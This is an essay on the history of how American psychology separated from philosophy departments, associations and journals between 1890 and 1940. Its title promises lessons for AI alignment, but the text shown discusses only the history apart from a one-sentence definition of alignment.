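# How American psychology separated from philosophy departments, 1890–1940, and what the case shows about AI alignment

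## Psychology within philosophy before 1892, and what independence means

Psychology became a separate discipline in American universities between about 1890 and 1940. At first, philosophers usually taught it in philosophy departments. By the end of the period, psychologists had their own laboratories, journals, association and doctorates, and most large universities had a psychology department. The separation happened in stages and at different times at different universities; Harvard kept both subjects in one department until 1934. This history also bears on newer research areas that draw their people and methods from established disciplines, such as AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, or other acceptable aims.

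### The college course in mental and moral philosophy

For most of the nineteenth century, American students studied the mind in their last year of college, under the name of mental philosophy. It covered how people perceive, remember, reason, feel and choose, while the companion subject of moral philosophy covered duties. *Philosophy in 19th Century American Colleges and Universities* (Geiger, 2022) describes a moral philosophy course that seniors usually took from the college president, almost always a minister, together with lessons on the evidences of Christianity. The course was meant to join everything they had studied into one account of what they owed God, their country and other people.

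The doctrine behind the course came from Scotland. John Witherspoon, a Scottish minister who became president of the college at Princeton in 1768, taught the Common Sense philosophy of Thomas Reid. On this view, the physical world is real, people can know it through reason, and the sense of right and wrong is inborn, like touch and smell. The philosophy suited colleges that held chapel twice a day, because Witherspoon also taught that reason could establish the truth of Christianity. Students learned largely by reciting from set books. In the late 1820s, Yale seniors recited three works by William Paley, a defender of Christian belief, and one on the philosophy of the mind by the Scottish writer Dugald Stewart. Francis Wayland, the president of Brown, published the most popular American textbook of moral philosophy in 1835, and two-thirds of it covered practical ethics.

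Mental philosophy was more intellectually active. Between 1837 and 1857, about one American textbook on it came out each year, most of them written by clergymen who were professors or college presidents. They divided the mind into faculties, chiefly understanding, taste and will. They focused mostly on the will, because the Calvinist theologian Jonathan Edwards had left American Protestants a long argument over whether it is free. From the 1840s teachers increasingly called the subject psychology, but it remained part of philosophy. Noah Porter of Yale defined psychology in 1868 as the science of the human soul. In the mid-1880s Porter, by then Yale's president, was still teaching seniors the same subjects that seniors had taken in the 1820s.

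The next generation of psychologists had little patience with this earlier teaching. In *A Quarter Century of Psychology in America* (1903), Buchner complained that pastors rather than psychologists had taught the subject, and that people had trusted the authority of books over free investigation of mental facts. He was writing in honour of G. Stanley Hall, a founder of the American laboratory movement, so he was unlikely to judge the clergymen fairly. Hatfield, in *Psychology Old and New* (2001), finds much more continuity. The older textbooks already covered the senses, memory, imagination, emotion, the will and the relation of mind to body, and much of their theory survived the introduction of experiments.

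### Research universities and the laboratory at Leipzig

The experiments needed a new kind of university. Cornell opened in 1868, teaching practical subjects alongside academic ones. Charles W. Eliot, president of Harvard from 1869, let undergraduates choose many of their courses. Johns Hopkins opened in 1876 for research and graduate training on the German model. Elective courses weakened the old arrangement in which every senior heard the same lessons from the president, and universities that rewarded research wanted specialists with doctorates.

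Philosophy was slow to benefit. In 1876 Hall and the Harvard physiologist William James both complained in the *Nation* about how badly American colleges taught the subject. Three years later Hall, with a new Harvard doctorate in philosophy, still saw only a "very small chance" of a post teaching it. Josiah Royce, who held one of the first Hopkins doctorates in philosophy, had the same trouble and taught English in California. George Sylvester Morris, an established scholar of Hegel, could get a post at Michigan only in modern languages.

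Laboratory work offered such people a way to stand out, and the place to learn it was Leipzig. Wilhelm Wundt had trained in medicine and assisted the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz at Heidelberg before taking a chair of philosophy at Leipzig in 1875. Historians usually date his psychological laboratory to 1879. Cattell (1928), who had been Wundt's first laboratory assistant, recalled a time when the laboratory was still Wundt's private undertaking. According to a history page from Le Moyne College, the university did not list it in the catalogue until 1885.

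One line of research at Leipzig timed mental acts by subtraction. Wundt set Cattell to react to coloured lights, first as soon as he saw the light and then only after he had recognised its colour. Subtracting the first reaction time from the second should give the time the mind needs to recognise the colour, which Wundt called apperception time. Cattell could not do the task as set, and this failure turned him away from introspection, the observation of one's own mental states, and towards objective measurement of responses. When he then proposed a thesis on reaction times that would also compare individuals, Wundt called the idea thoroughly American. Cattell did the work in his own rooms with his own apparatus.

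From the 1880s, American writers called psychology that used laboratory experiments and measurements "the new psychology" to distinguish it from the older metaphysical kind. It spread quickly. Geiger counts twenty American universities that opened laboratories between 1887 and 1892, eight of them led by professors who had earned doctorates under Wundt.

But the laboratory these Americans had seen in Leipzig was part of philosophy. Wundt wrote a logic, an ethics and a system of philosophy, each at least seven hundred pages long in its later editions. According to Cattell, he usually spent five or ten minutes in the laboratory after a lecture. Kusch (1995), in *Psychologism*, describes Wundt's view that philosophy should build on the results of the sciences and unite them into a consistent whole. A student who returned to America with that view had no reason to want a department separate from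 philosophy.

### The American founders

Six people recur in the early history of American psychology, and they came to the field from different backgrounds. William James's only degree was in medicine, from Harvard. He taught anatomy and physiology there from 1872, moved to the philosophy department in 1880, and in 1890 published *The Principles of Psychology*, a two-volume survey of the field. G. Stanley Hall studied under James, received his Harvard doctorate in 1878, and then went to Leipzig. He opened a laboratory at Johns Hopkins in 1883 and left in 1888 to become the first president of Clark University. George Trumbull Ladd, a clergyman, became professor of philosophy at Yale in 1881. His *Elements of Physiological Psychology* (1887) was the first systematic textbook on the subject in English, and it included an argument that the mind is a spiritual being.

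The other three studied at Leipzig. James McKeen Cattell was there, with breaks, from 1881 to 1886, became professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania in 1888, and moved to Columbia in 1891. Hugo Münsterberg, a German, wrote a dissertation on voluntary action that Wundt rejected, according to Cattell because it conflicted with Wundt's theories. Harvard hired him from Freiburg in 1892 to direct its laboratory, on the advice of James, who wanted to give up experimental work. Edward Bradford Titchener, an Englishman, studied philosophy at Oxford before going to Leipzig and arrived at Cornell in 1892. His laboratory belonged to the university's new school of philosophy.

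These six are hard to sort into philosophers and scientists. James's title changed to professor of psychology in 1889 and back to professor of philosophy in 1897. Hatfield notes that neither James nor Ladd expected experiment to define the new psychology, yet both recognised psychology as a subject in its own right. A person could consider psychology a distinct science and still be content to teach it in a philosophy department.

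### How a new role begins

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, give the best-known sociological account of where such people came from. As Kusch summarises it, a new science arises only when there is a new professional role to fill. In Germany physiology had more prestige than philosophy, but the chances of getting a chair were better in philosophy. A physiologist who moved into philosophy could improve his prospects and keep some of physiology's prestige by bringing its experimental methods with him. Ben-David and Collins used the term "role hybridization" for applying the methods of one's old discipline to the subject of a new one in this way. Critics have replied that German philosophy was more crowded than the theory requires, and that many philosophers took up experiment to gain an edge over rivals in their own field. Ash (1980), in *Academic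 Politics in the History of Science*, doubts that the account fits anyone except Wundt. Among the American founders, James comes closest, having moved from physiology to philosophy. Hall's doctorate was already in philosophy, and Ladd came from the ministry.

Even if the theory is right about Wundt, it explains how a new role begins, not how a field leaves the department that houses it. In Germany, the new role spread while its holders remained professors of philosophy. Experimental psychologists held three of the country's 39 full professorships of philosophy in 1892 and ten of 44 in 1913, according to a contemporary count that Kusch reports.

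### What a university department controlled

In the old college the president taught the senior course and often had a large say in who taught everything else. The new universities divided their teachers into departments, one to a discipline or to a group of related disciplines. Four things came to rest largely with the department:

- The budget paid for assistants, apparatus and books. Psychologists in a philosophy department had to ask for brass instruments out of the same funds that paid for lectures on Kant.
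- Appointments began with the department, which proposed whom to hire and whom to promote.
- Courses were also its business: what to offer, what to require of students, and who would teach the large introductory class.
- Degrees depended on it too, since its members admitted doctoral students, examined them and judged their dissertations.

None of this power was absolute. Presidents and trustees made the final decisions about money and posts, and Eliot often chose young teachers at Harvard on his own estimate of their intelligence and character. But it still mattered a great deal who judged the candidates. Cattell remembered winning a fellowship in philosophy at Johns Hopkins with a thesis on the German philosopher Hermann Lotze. The judge was the professor of Latin, who by Cattell's account knew even less philosophy than Cattell did. Cattell thought a better-informed judge would have chosen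 John Dewey.

Belonging to a philosophy department also had advantages for psychologists. At Cornell, the businessman Henry W. Sage endowed a chair for teaching mental philosophy and ethics from a Christian standpoint. He then gave another $200,000 for what became the Sage School of Philosophy, which opened in 1891 with eight teachers, a library and a psychological laboratory. Sage was interested in philosophy and Christian teaching, but his gift also provided rooms for the experimenters.

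### The six marks of independence

A field can gain control over its affairs in stages, so the word "independent" is too coarse to describe psychology at any one date. It helps to break independence into six marks that a historian can look for separately.

- Dedicated posts are jobs for teaching and studying psychology alone. Wundt's chair was in philosophy, and Hall's at Johns Hopkins covered education as well. Buchner and Cattell both give the chair at Pennsylvania as the first in America for psychology by itself, though Cattell, who held it, was hardly a neutral witness.
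- A laboratory is a set of rooms and instruments with a regular income to keep them going. Harvard's experimenters worked for years in two rooms of the Scientific School building, until the apparatus choked them and James raised several thousand dollars in 1890 for better quarters.
- A journal counts when its editors select papers by the field's own standards. Wundt's *Philosophische Studien* printed laboratory reports together with his articles on philosophy. Hall founded the *American Journal of Psychology* in 1887 for psychology.
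- An association with its own entry rule lets its members decide who is a psychologist. The American Psychological Association dates from 1892.
- A doctorate means a degree in psychology, with psychologists as the main examiners. Hall wrote on the new psychology at Harvard, but his degree was in philosophy. Cattell, for his Leipzig degree, had to satisfy a physicist and a zoologist.
- A department of psychology has its own budget and proposes its own appointments.

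These six marks differ in whose consent they require. Journals and associations don't belong to any single university, so a few energetic people with some money could start one without a university president's approval. Posts, laboratories and doctorates need a university's consent, but they can all exist within a philosophy department. Only a separate department removes money and hiring from the philosophers' control.

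Buchner used a shorter list. He wrote that by 1888 American psychology had the journal, book, workshop, teacher and college class that a growing science needed. This list fairly describes an established subject, and three of its five items correspond to marks of independence. It omits control of appointments, understandably, because a subject can flourish for a long time without that control.

Johns Hopkins shows how fragile psychology's position could be when it had only some of the marks of independence. By 1887 psychology there had a laboratory in a private house next to the university, a professor with psychology in his title, and a journal. But it had no department of its own, and almost everything depended on Hall. When he left for Clark in 1888, he recruited the psychologists who had worked with him, which, according to Geiger, emptied the Hopkins philosophy department. The laboratory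 closed, its apparatus was dispersed, and Hopkins had no psychology laboratory again until James Mark Baldwin and George Stratton re-established one years later. The journal, which had never depended on the building, continued and was in its fourteenth volume when Buchner wrote for it in 1903. A psychology department with its own budget would probably still have lost Hall, but it would have had a vacancy to fill and colleagues with a reason to choose another psychologist.

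## The arguments over whether psychology belonged with philosophy

Control over money and posts was one reason for psychologists to want a department of their own. There was also an argument about what kind of subject psychology had become. No one author stated it in quite this form, but its steps recur in papers and addresses from the 1890s onwards:

1. Psychologists now answer their questions by experiment.
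2. A field belongs with the other fields that use its method.
3. Experiment is the method of the natural sciences.
4. Psychology therefore belongs with the natural sciences and not with philosophy.

Some people who accepted this conclusion meant only that psychology is a science. Others meant that psychologists can do their work without philosophy, or that universities should give them a separate department. Several leading figures accepted one of these claims and rejected another.

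The word "science" caused some of the confusion. Green (2001) points out in *Institutions of Early Experimental Psychology* that Americans of the 1890s applied it to any work that was rigorous, took its facts from empirical research and belonged to recognised experts. Many people asked whether philosophy would soon be scientific in this sense. People who called psychology a science were often contrasting it with the teaching of the old clergymen rather than with philosophy.

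### James's plea and his disagreement with Ladd

"A Plea for Psychology as a 'Natural Science'" (1892), the most famous argument for that position, hardly mentions experiment. William James wrote it in reply to George Trumbull Ladd, who had criticised James's *Principles of Psychology* in the first issue of a new journal, the *Philosophical Review*. Ladd disliked the growing habit of explaining mental life through the brain. He wanted psychologists to recognise the mind as a real being that develops its own powers according to its own laws.

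In *A Plea for Psychology as a 'Natural Science'* (1892), James denied that he had ever called psychology a finished science. He wrote that it was about where physics had been before Galileo, and that he had treated it like a natural science to help it become one.

James described a natural science as a part of the truth that people separate from the rest because doing so is useful. Its practitioners make some convenient assumptions and decline to answer further questions about them. Physicists assume that a material world exists and that bodies act on one another, and they leave it to philosophers to ask how this is possible. James thought psychologists should likewise assume that a physical world exists, that states of mind exist, and that states of mind know other things. They could then look for the laws that connect mental states with one another and with events in the body.

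James had a practical reason for this division of labour. Teachers, prison wardens, doctors, clergymen and heads of asylums all wanted rules for influencing the people in their charge, and few of them cared what a mind ultimately is. He also noted that almost all the new life in psychology had come from biologists, doctors and psychical researchers (who studied such things as reports of telepathy). They had little taste for general philosophy, and James thought it unsafe to force it on them.

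James therefore proposed a truce between theorists who believed that mental states consist of smaller psychic units and those who believed that they are acts of a spiritual entity. Both groups could accept the mental state itself as the basic datum and, within psychology, say nothing about what lay behind it. Ladd's real being had no place in such a science because no specific predictions followed from it. An observer could learn its character only by watching how it responded to signals from the nervous system. James added in a footnote that reincarnation would have made the theory more useful, since one might then guess what sort of body the being would join next.

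Ladd's better objection was that brain states are almost impossible to observe. James conceded that an exact account of them was far out of reach. But physiologists knew that nerve currents follow paths and take a fraction of a second to travel them, and they had linked the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, to vision. Mental states also vary with outside stimuli and with currents in the sensory nerves, and both were much easier to study than brain states. A critic who rejected all brain explanations would have to give up the accepted account of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

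James separated psychology from philosophy by the questions each asks, not by method. He left the final judgment to philosophers, who would examine all of psychology's laws once psychologists had established them. Ladd's real being would have its best chance then. The essay does not discuss departments. James was more modest still at the end of his shorter textbook, also from 1892. In a passage reprinted by The Harvard Crimson, he called "psychology as a natural science" "a phrase of diffidence, and not of arrogance".

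The truce depended on a datum that nobody disputed, and the philosopher George Herbert Mead doubted that there was one. In *The Definition of the Psychical*, he argued that psychologists abstract their subject matter from concrete experience, so they must explain how they do this and cannot simply take mental states as given. Later events partly supported him. In 1904 James himself published an article asking whether consciousness exists. According to Wozniak's *Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It"* (1997), this set off a decade of argument in which writers variously described consciousness as a stream, a relation, a kind of awareness, a regulator of future behaviour and a by-product of the nerves. Psychologists who disagreed about consciousness also disagreed about how to observe it, whereas physicists could read the same dial even if they disagreed about matter in itself.

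### Hall's list of insoluble problems

G. Stanley Hall wanted a sharper break. In *The Unity of Mental Science*, an address to a congress in St. Louis in 1904, he called for more specialisation "between men, departments, and institutions". He thought psychologists were still captivated by problems inherited from philosophy and theology: the nature of ultimate reality, the relation of mind to body, the freedom of the will, and the future of the soul. In his view, these could never be problems for a scientific psychology because nobody could answer them. Hall was equally impatient with the theory of knowledge, and thought it as pointless to make a psychologist prove that other people have minds as to hold up a chemist or an astronomer with such questions.

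But Hall's programme fits the argument from method badly. He warned psychologists against mathematics as well as metaphysics, and he believed that almost every attempt to apply mathematics to the mind, beyond the simple treatment of statistics, had been an illusion. He wanted psychologists to learn from field naturalists, children, asylums, criminals, religious revivals and literature as well as from the laboratory. He also claimed philosophy's subjects for psychology, which gave philosophers more to fear than James's division of labour did. He held that psychology properly included logic, ethics, aesthetics, the theory of knowledge and metaphysics, and that the great systems of philosophy would become evidence about the minds of the people who had written them.

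### Experimenters who wanted to keep philosophy

Some of the strongest defenders of psychology's tie with philosophy ran laboratories. At the first annual meeting of the Psychological Association, in December 1892, Hugo Münsterberg complained that his fellow experimenters were "rich in decimals but poor in ideas". Ladd called for closer ties between the two subjects in his presidential address a year later. James Mark Baldwin wrote in 1894 that the new work made psychology's old connection with philosophy closer and more reasonable rather than cutting it. Green cites all three against the usual story that experimenters founded the association to get away from philosophers.

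The review *Psychology at the St. Louis Congress* reports Baldwin's view that modern psychology rests on two commitments: that all phenomena belong to a natural order with discoverable laws, and that there is a method for discovering them. He noted that psychologists had taken both from the older sciences. But in the preface to his textbook *Senses and intellect* (1889), he had written that psychology needed new philosophical conceptions of its scope and function, apart from any new facts.

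These remarks rest on the idea that a measurement is useless until one knows what it measures. For example, Wundt's subtraction of reaction times works only if recognising a colour is a separate act that adds its own duration and leaves everything else unchanged, an assumption that more precise timing does not test.

This is a good argument for thinking about concepts, but a weaker one for leaving that thinking to philosophers. Cattell, for example, responded to the trouble with Wundt's method by trying a different experiment.

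### The debate of December 1905

The Psychological and Philosophical Associations jointly debated the question at Harvard on 27 December 1905, the day the university opened a new building for philosophy. The Harvard Crimson gave the topic as the affiliation of psychology with philosophy and the natural sciences. Münsterberg, who directed the Harvard laboratory, spoke first. The other speakers were Hall, the Chicago psychologist James Rowland Angell, the philosophers Frank Thilly and A. E. Taylor, and the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald.

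Münsterberg (1906) printed his opening remarks in *Harvard Psychological Studies, Volume 2*. He explained why he had not asked for rooms among the biologists or a new wing of the physics laboratory, though he had been free to request either. He first agreed with much of the other side's case, including that experimental psychology was an independent and exact discipline and that no psychologist should appeal to the Absolute when his instruments gave doubtful readings. He then gave several reasons for staying with philosophy.

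He began by arguing that psychological and physical laboratories are only superficially alike. Physicists measure their objects, he said, but no psychologist had ever measured a mental state. Mental states are qualities, and one is never a multiple of another, so the instruments measure only the physical conditions that go with them. Three of his laboratory's doctoral dissertations from the previous year had used no instruments. When a western university asked what a practical course in experimental psychology would cost, he replied that it would need the salary of a good psychologist and perhaps a dollar's worth of cardboard, string and coloured paper. These are fair points against treating psychology as a kind of physics, but they don't show that it isn't a natural science, since much of natural history is qualitative too.

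Münsterberg's more serious reason was that psychologists need philosophy to understand how they arrive at their facts. People do not come across a decision, a feeling or a memory image in the way they come across stones and stars, he said. By the time a psychologist can describe a mental state as an object with causes, he has already transformed the experience he started from. Münsterberg said that psychologists without philosophical training walked "like somnambulists on the edge of the roof".

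Münsterberg also predicted that separation would affect what psychologists studied. He said that laboratories that turned towards natural science mostly studied sensation, perception and reactions, which physiologists such as Helmholtz already studied very well, while laboratories that stayed close to the theory of knowledge studied attention, memory, feeling and thought. He thought that if psychologists could do only what physiologists did, they should give up their profession. He gave no count of laboratories as evidence, and his own volume supports the claim only in part. Of its 23 studies, 13 concern feeling, association or attention. The other ten deal with vision, movement and animals, including frogs, pigeons and crayfish.

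Münsterberg ended with a letter from Wundt, who was glad that Harvard's psychologists had not moved in with the naturalists. Wundt believed that psychology belonged to philosophy for all time, and that "only then can psychology keep its necessary independence". He evidently meant independence from the natural sciences. Both men thought that staying with philosophy protected psychology from being absorbed by physiology.

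Taylor disagreed with them. *O Lugar da Psicologia na Classificação das Ciências* (Souza and Nunes Filho, 2023), a Portuguese translation of the paper he read, reports that he placed psychology nearer to the natural sciences than to the philosophical ones. Taylor, a philosopher, was willing to let psychology separate from philosophy, while the director of a laboratory with two dozen rooms wanted to keep them together, so the speakers did not simply side with their own professions.

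Two years earlier, in *The Relations of Structural and Functional Psychology to Philosophy* (1903), Angell had distinguished the study of what consciousness consists of, structural psychology, from the study of what it does, functional psychology. Structural psychology resembles anatomy, and its practitioners can list sensations and feelings without entering another discipline. Functional psychology resembles physiology and is harder to separate from other subjects. Angell argued that consciousness helps an organism to live, and that thinking can help only if it separates true beliefs from false ones. A full account of how thinking works must therefore explain how it succeeds in doing this, which is the business of logic. He argued in the same way that a full account of the will leads into ethics. As further evidence, he noted that logicians already wrote a great deal of psychology, which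 filled two-thirds of the first volume of a standard German work by Christoph Sigwart.

The doubtful step in this is Angell's view that a true belief just is one that works in practice as a whole. Someone who thinks a false belief could serve an organism perfectly well will still want to separate the psychologist's question of how people reason from the logician's question of how they ought to reason. Angell drew no practical conclusion. He said he did not mean to criticise the existing boundaries, only to show that they were more arbitrary than people admitted.

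### The philosophers' case for letting psychology go

The debate continued at other meetings. In December 1908 J. MacBride Sterrett devoted his presidential address at the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology to it. He noted that the Library of Congress shelved empirical psychology under physiology. His own argument closely resembled the four-step argument. He reviewed the current schools of psychology and found that their aims, their methods and most of their subject matter resembled those of the natural sciences. These schools had stopped studying consciousness, and they looked for causes, whereas the philosophical disciplines set standards. He concluded that they should join the natural sciences.

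But Sterrett asked that the older introspective psychology keep its work and its name, and he suggested that the new science call itself "hypo-psychics". He argued for separation as a way to protect the old psychology from the new.

Hume (1909), in *The Proper Affiliation of Psychology*, replied for the University of Toronto, where philosophy and psychology remained together. He thought that psychologists analyse the content of experience and philosophers study how it fits together, so each group needs the other. He also claimed that people who renounce metaphysics usually adopt a materialist metaphysics without noticing. He argued that if every belief is just the effect of mechanical causes, there is no difference between fact and fancy, and science collapses. That conclusion does not follow, because an explanation of how someone came to hold a belief can leave open whether the belief is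 true.

Ladd, who also commented on the address, was more accommodating than he had been in 1892. He was happy for psychologists to ally with any science that could help them, and he called psychology the best preparation for philosophy. But he would not accept physiologists or biologists taking over psychology. He argued that the facts of consciousness were psychology's own data, and that physiologists who studied the sense organs were borrowing from psychologists.

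### Watson's way out

All these people assumed that psychology was about the mind. John B. Watson, a professor at Johns Hopkins, dropped that assumption in 1913, the same year as one symposium on the question and two years before another. He told an audience at Columbia University that psychology should be an objective, experimental branch of natural science that aimed to predict and control behaviour. He blamed introspection for psychology's failure to win an undisputed place among the sciences. He proposed to abandon both introspection and the use of consciousness as a standard for interpreting results.

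James had also made prediction and control the aim of every natural science, but he had kept mental states as what psychology should predict. Watson's version suited the argument from method much better, because psychologists who study only behaviour do use the methods of the natural sciences. Researchers were already using those methods, and Wozniak traces forty years of objective work before Watson, including the ant mazes that Sir John Lubbock described in 1882 and Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1898, which timed how long animals took to respond correctly on each trial.

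Almost all psychologists agreed that their claim to a science separate from biology and physiology depended on consciousness. Watson gave up that claim, which exposed psychology to the absorption that Münsterberg and Wundt had feared. Behaviourists later responded by making learning their central subject. As Wozniak stresses, Watson's view gained little ground for more than ten years, and then spread by attracting younger psychologists rather than converting older ones.

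Watson did not show that psychologists could manage without philosophy. No experiment can establish that psychology ought to exclude consciousness, since that is a claim about what the experiments should be for. Behaviourists soon disagreed about how to explain the mind. Karl Lashley held that physiology could account completely for conscious phenomena, while Mead explained mind and self as products of social behaviour. Philosophers such as Edgar Singer supplied some of the movement's theory.

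Titchener replied to Watson in *On Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1914). He wrote that all sciences ultimately use observation and have the same subject matter, human experience, but differ in the point of view from which they regard it. If Titchener was right, the second step of the argument fails, because shared methods do not show which fields belong together. The history of psychology gives another reason to doubt that step. Helmholtz and other physiologists had studied sensation experimentally before there were any psychological laboratories, so grouping fields by method would have made much of the new psychology part of physiology, which hardly any psychologist wanted.

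### Introspection, the mind–body problem and the will

The first step, that psychologists answer their questions by experiment, is only partly true of the period before Watson. In a typical study, the experimenter carefully controlled a light, sound or weight, but the evidence was a trained observer's introspective report of what it was like. British writers had been arguing over the value of introspection since the 1870s. According to Hatfield, the physician Henry Maudsley objected that observers disagree, that introspection disturbs the mental state being observed, and that it leaves out children, animals and everything unconscious. George Henry Lewes and James Ward answered that there was no other way to access conscious states.

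Angell also questioned whether the separate sensations an observer finds when analysing a perception were there all along or were produced by the analysis. Two laboratories could get identical reports and still disagree about this. On this point, Münsterberg seems to have been right that the results meant little without some philosophical work on the concepts.

The problem of how mind and body are related is a better case for the separatists. William Carpenter, an English physiologist, believed that mind and body act on each other and that our awareness of willing is enough to refute materialism. Maudsley believed that mental states are brain states. Despite this disagreement, both wrote books on the mind in the 1870s that covered the nervous system and then the usual psychological topics, and both concluded that much mental activity is unconscious. Thilly lectured on the interaction of mind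 and body as president of the Western Philosophical Association. James's truce worked on this problem because psychologists could leave it to Thilly without changing their experiments.

Münsterberg gave the most careful treatment of the will. In a 1903 address, printed in the same volume as his debate speech, he argued that we do not observe our will as we observe objects; we simply are the beings who will. On his account, scientists choose, for their own purposes, to describe the world, including people, as a chain of causes. Because this description results from a free choice, it cannot prove that choice is unfree. A critic may reply that scientists can regard themselves as free to choose a method even if their choice has causes. But even if Münsterberg was right, an experiment on voluntary movement would have the same result whether or not the experimenter had heard of his theory. His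 argument gave psychologists a reason to know the limits of their science, but it did not show that they needed philosophers in order to practise it.

John Dewey thought that whether psychology belonged with philosophy depended on what an individual mind is. He wrote in *The Influence of Darwin on Philosophy and Other Essays* that if psychologists study a private, self-contained sphere of consciousness, their work has no important connection with philosophy. But if the individual is thoroughly social, psychologists cannot isolate such a sphere, even for scientific purposes. A university could not determine which view was true from method alone.

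### From a science to a department

None of these arguments settles by itself whether psychology needed its own department. Münsterberg insisted that psychology was an exact and independent science, yet he wanted it to stay in philosophy. Being a science would justify a separate department only if departments should group subjects by the kind of knowledge they produce. Universities did not always group them this way. Titchener's laboratory was as devoted to experiment as any in the country, and it was part of Cornell's school of philosophy.

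Those who wanted psychology to stay with philosophy had a similar gap in their argument. Even if every psychological experiment needs philosophical concepts, psychologists do not have to share a department with philosophers, just as physicists need mathematics but do not have to share a department with mathematicians. Psychologists could have required their students to take philosophy courses, or read philosophy themselves, as James, Ladd and Baldwin all did.

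Münsterberg worried mainly about the students. In the 1905 debate he said that if the laboratory moved to the naturalists, graduates would flock to psychological research with no philosophical training, and "soon enough a merely psychological doctorate would be demanded". This was a clear reason to want philosophers to set the degree requirements. Hall's complaint about insoluble problems supports the opposite arrangement, because a student examined by metaphysicians has to spend time on metaphysics. Even so, a university could have satisfied Hall on this point by letting psychologists set and examine their own doctorate within a philosophy department.

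## How associations and journals divided

Psychologists and philosophers first began to separate in their associations and journals, which they could divide without any university's consent. The separation still took more than ten years, and many of them belonged to both sides throughout.

### The founding of the Psychological Association

Early in 1892 G. Stanley Hall wrote to scholars interested in psychology and invited them to form an association. Physiologists and other specialists had already begun to found their own societies outside the large and rather old-fashioned American Association for the Advancement of Science. Twenty-six people accepted. Most of them met at Clark University on 8 July to found the American Psychological Association, and they elected five more members, bringing the total to 31.

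The first members of the American Psychological Association had mixed backgrounds. Green (2001), in *Introduction to Section III*, counts two asylum doctors, two specialists in education and several philosophers among the first 26. The philosophers included John Dewey, Josiah Royce and George Fullerton, who presided at the founding. Fernberger (1932), a former secretary of the Association, wrote its history from the minutes in *The American Psychological Association*. He doubted that more than 20 of the first 31 members could have become full members under the rules of his day.

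Only 18 members came to the first annual meeting, in Philadelphia that December. They heard twelve papers, on topics such as pain, reaction times and judging thickness by touch, and none was purely philosophical. But they also elected eleven new members, at least four of whom were known mainly as philosophers. One of the four, J. G. Schurman of Cornell, received a seat on the Council, the small committee that ran the Association. At the next meeting, Royce read a paper on the Puritan writer John Bunyan, and Nicholas Murray Butler read one on the Greek philosopher Anaximander. These papers had little to do with psychology and seem to have annoyed some members.

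The constitution of 1894 gave the Association's object as "the advancement of Psychology as a science" and opened membership to anyone engaged in that work. Some historians of psychology have taken this wording as a sign that the founders wanted to keep philosophers out. Green thinks this unlikely, because many philosophers already belonged and "science" then had a broad meaning. Fernberger names the drafters as James, Cattell and Baldwin, and two of the three wrote philosophy themselves, which supports Green's view.

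### The dispute over the programs

At the business meeting of 1895, an unidentified member suggested forming a philosophical society, or a philosophical section within the Association. The members referred the question to the Council, with full power to act.

In 1896 the *American Journal of Psychology* published an unsigned editorial about experimenters withdrawing from the meetings. Green cites the historian Michael Sokal's opinion that Titchener almost certainly wrote it. The writer regretted the withdrawal and blamed the way the meetings were run, which favoured philosophical psychologists and left experimenters little to do. The writer did not accuse the philosophers of pushing themselves forward, but thought that setting aside time for philosophy at each meeting made matters worse. So not every experimenter saw a separate session as a way to contain the philosophers.

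The organisers of the 1896 meeting nevertheless put the distinctly philosophical papers into a single session. They added a third morning to the usual two days to make room for it. Lightner Witmer, who founded a psychological clinic at Pennsylvania that year, wanted more than this and made three proposals:

- The Council should accept only papers on psychological subjects.
- It should draw up a plan for an American philosophical or metaphysical association, which would be affiliated with the existing scientific societies.
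- When it nominated new members, it should tell the Association what each of them had contributed to psychology.

Fernberger believed that Witmer was trying to exclude philosophers from the Association entirely. Green replies that the proposals would have kept out only people who did not work on psychology, so a philosopher who wrote about perception could have stayed. Green's reading fits the first and third proposals better, but the second suggests that Witmer expected many philosophers to leave. The Council apparently did little about a philosophical association, but in 1897 the members voted for a nomination form that asked for each candidate's position and publications.

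In 1897 the Association's members split into two groups for an afternoon. One discussed physical and mental tests, and the other met under J. E. Creighton, an idealist philosopher from Cornell, to hear what the secretary's report called "psychological papers". Green suspects a misprint for "philosophical", since all the Association's papers were supposed to be psychological.

Edmund Sanford of Clark raised the matter again in 1898. He moved that the Council report on a possible philosophical section, that the secretary group the philosophical papers into one session where possible, and that every member receive a letter asking for an opinion. Too few people attended the business meeting to settle the matter, so they postponed a decision. The only published comment came from Charles Bliss, who opposed the motion partly because "our best psychologists are among our best philosophers". Nobody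 now knows how the members answered the letter. At the 1899 meeting, an experimental section and a philosophical section ran at the same time for the last two of the three days.

By this time the members were arguing mostly about space on the program. The philosophical section seems to have grown each year, and philosophers continued to hold office. Fullerton was president in 1896, Dewey in 1899 and Royce in 1901. In 1898, the year of Sanford's motion, the members held a symposium on how the will is related to belief. Most of them probably did not want the philosophers to leave.

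### Three new philosophical societies

Three days after the 1899 meeting, philosophers met in Kansas City and founded the Western Philosophical Association. Green concludes that the founders were responding more to distance than to any quarrel between disciplines. Only six of the 46 charter members belonged to the Psychological Association, but that association had only ten members west of the Mississippi. Three of the four who did not join the new society lived in California, farther west than any of its members.

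In 1900, Midwestern members of the Psychological Association likewise complained that they could not easily attend its annual meetings, which had all been held in the north-east, according to a history from the Eastern Psychological Association. The Association met in Chicago the next year, where it held a joint session with the Western philosophers. It also allowed members to form local sections. Philosophers gave about a quarter of the papers in the early years of the New York section.

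The Western philosophers had not given up psychology either. At their first annual meeting, in Lincoln, Nebraska, in January 1901, they heard papers on the psychology of profanity, of literary style and of imitation. Only two papers were not obviously about psychology.

The Philosophical Association, organized in 1901, was larger and closer to the Psychological Association. Of its 98 charter members, 62 also belonged to the Psychological Association, counting two who had just resigned. They included Hall, Cattell and Münsterberg, and younger experimenters such as Edward Thorndike, Margaret Washburn and Robert Woodworth. Creighton, who had chaired the second group in 1897, became president. James refused to join, saying that a philosopher is "a lone beast dwelling in his individual burrow", but he joined in 1904 and was president three years later.

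The first annual meeting, at Columbia in the spring of 1902, included much less psychology than the Western one. Creighton spoke on the purpose of a philosophical association. Green counted only two of the other fourteen papers as clearly about psychology and three more as having some connection with it. The remaining nine would have been out of place at the Psychological Association if the Council had adopted Witmer's first proposal.

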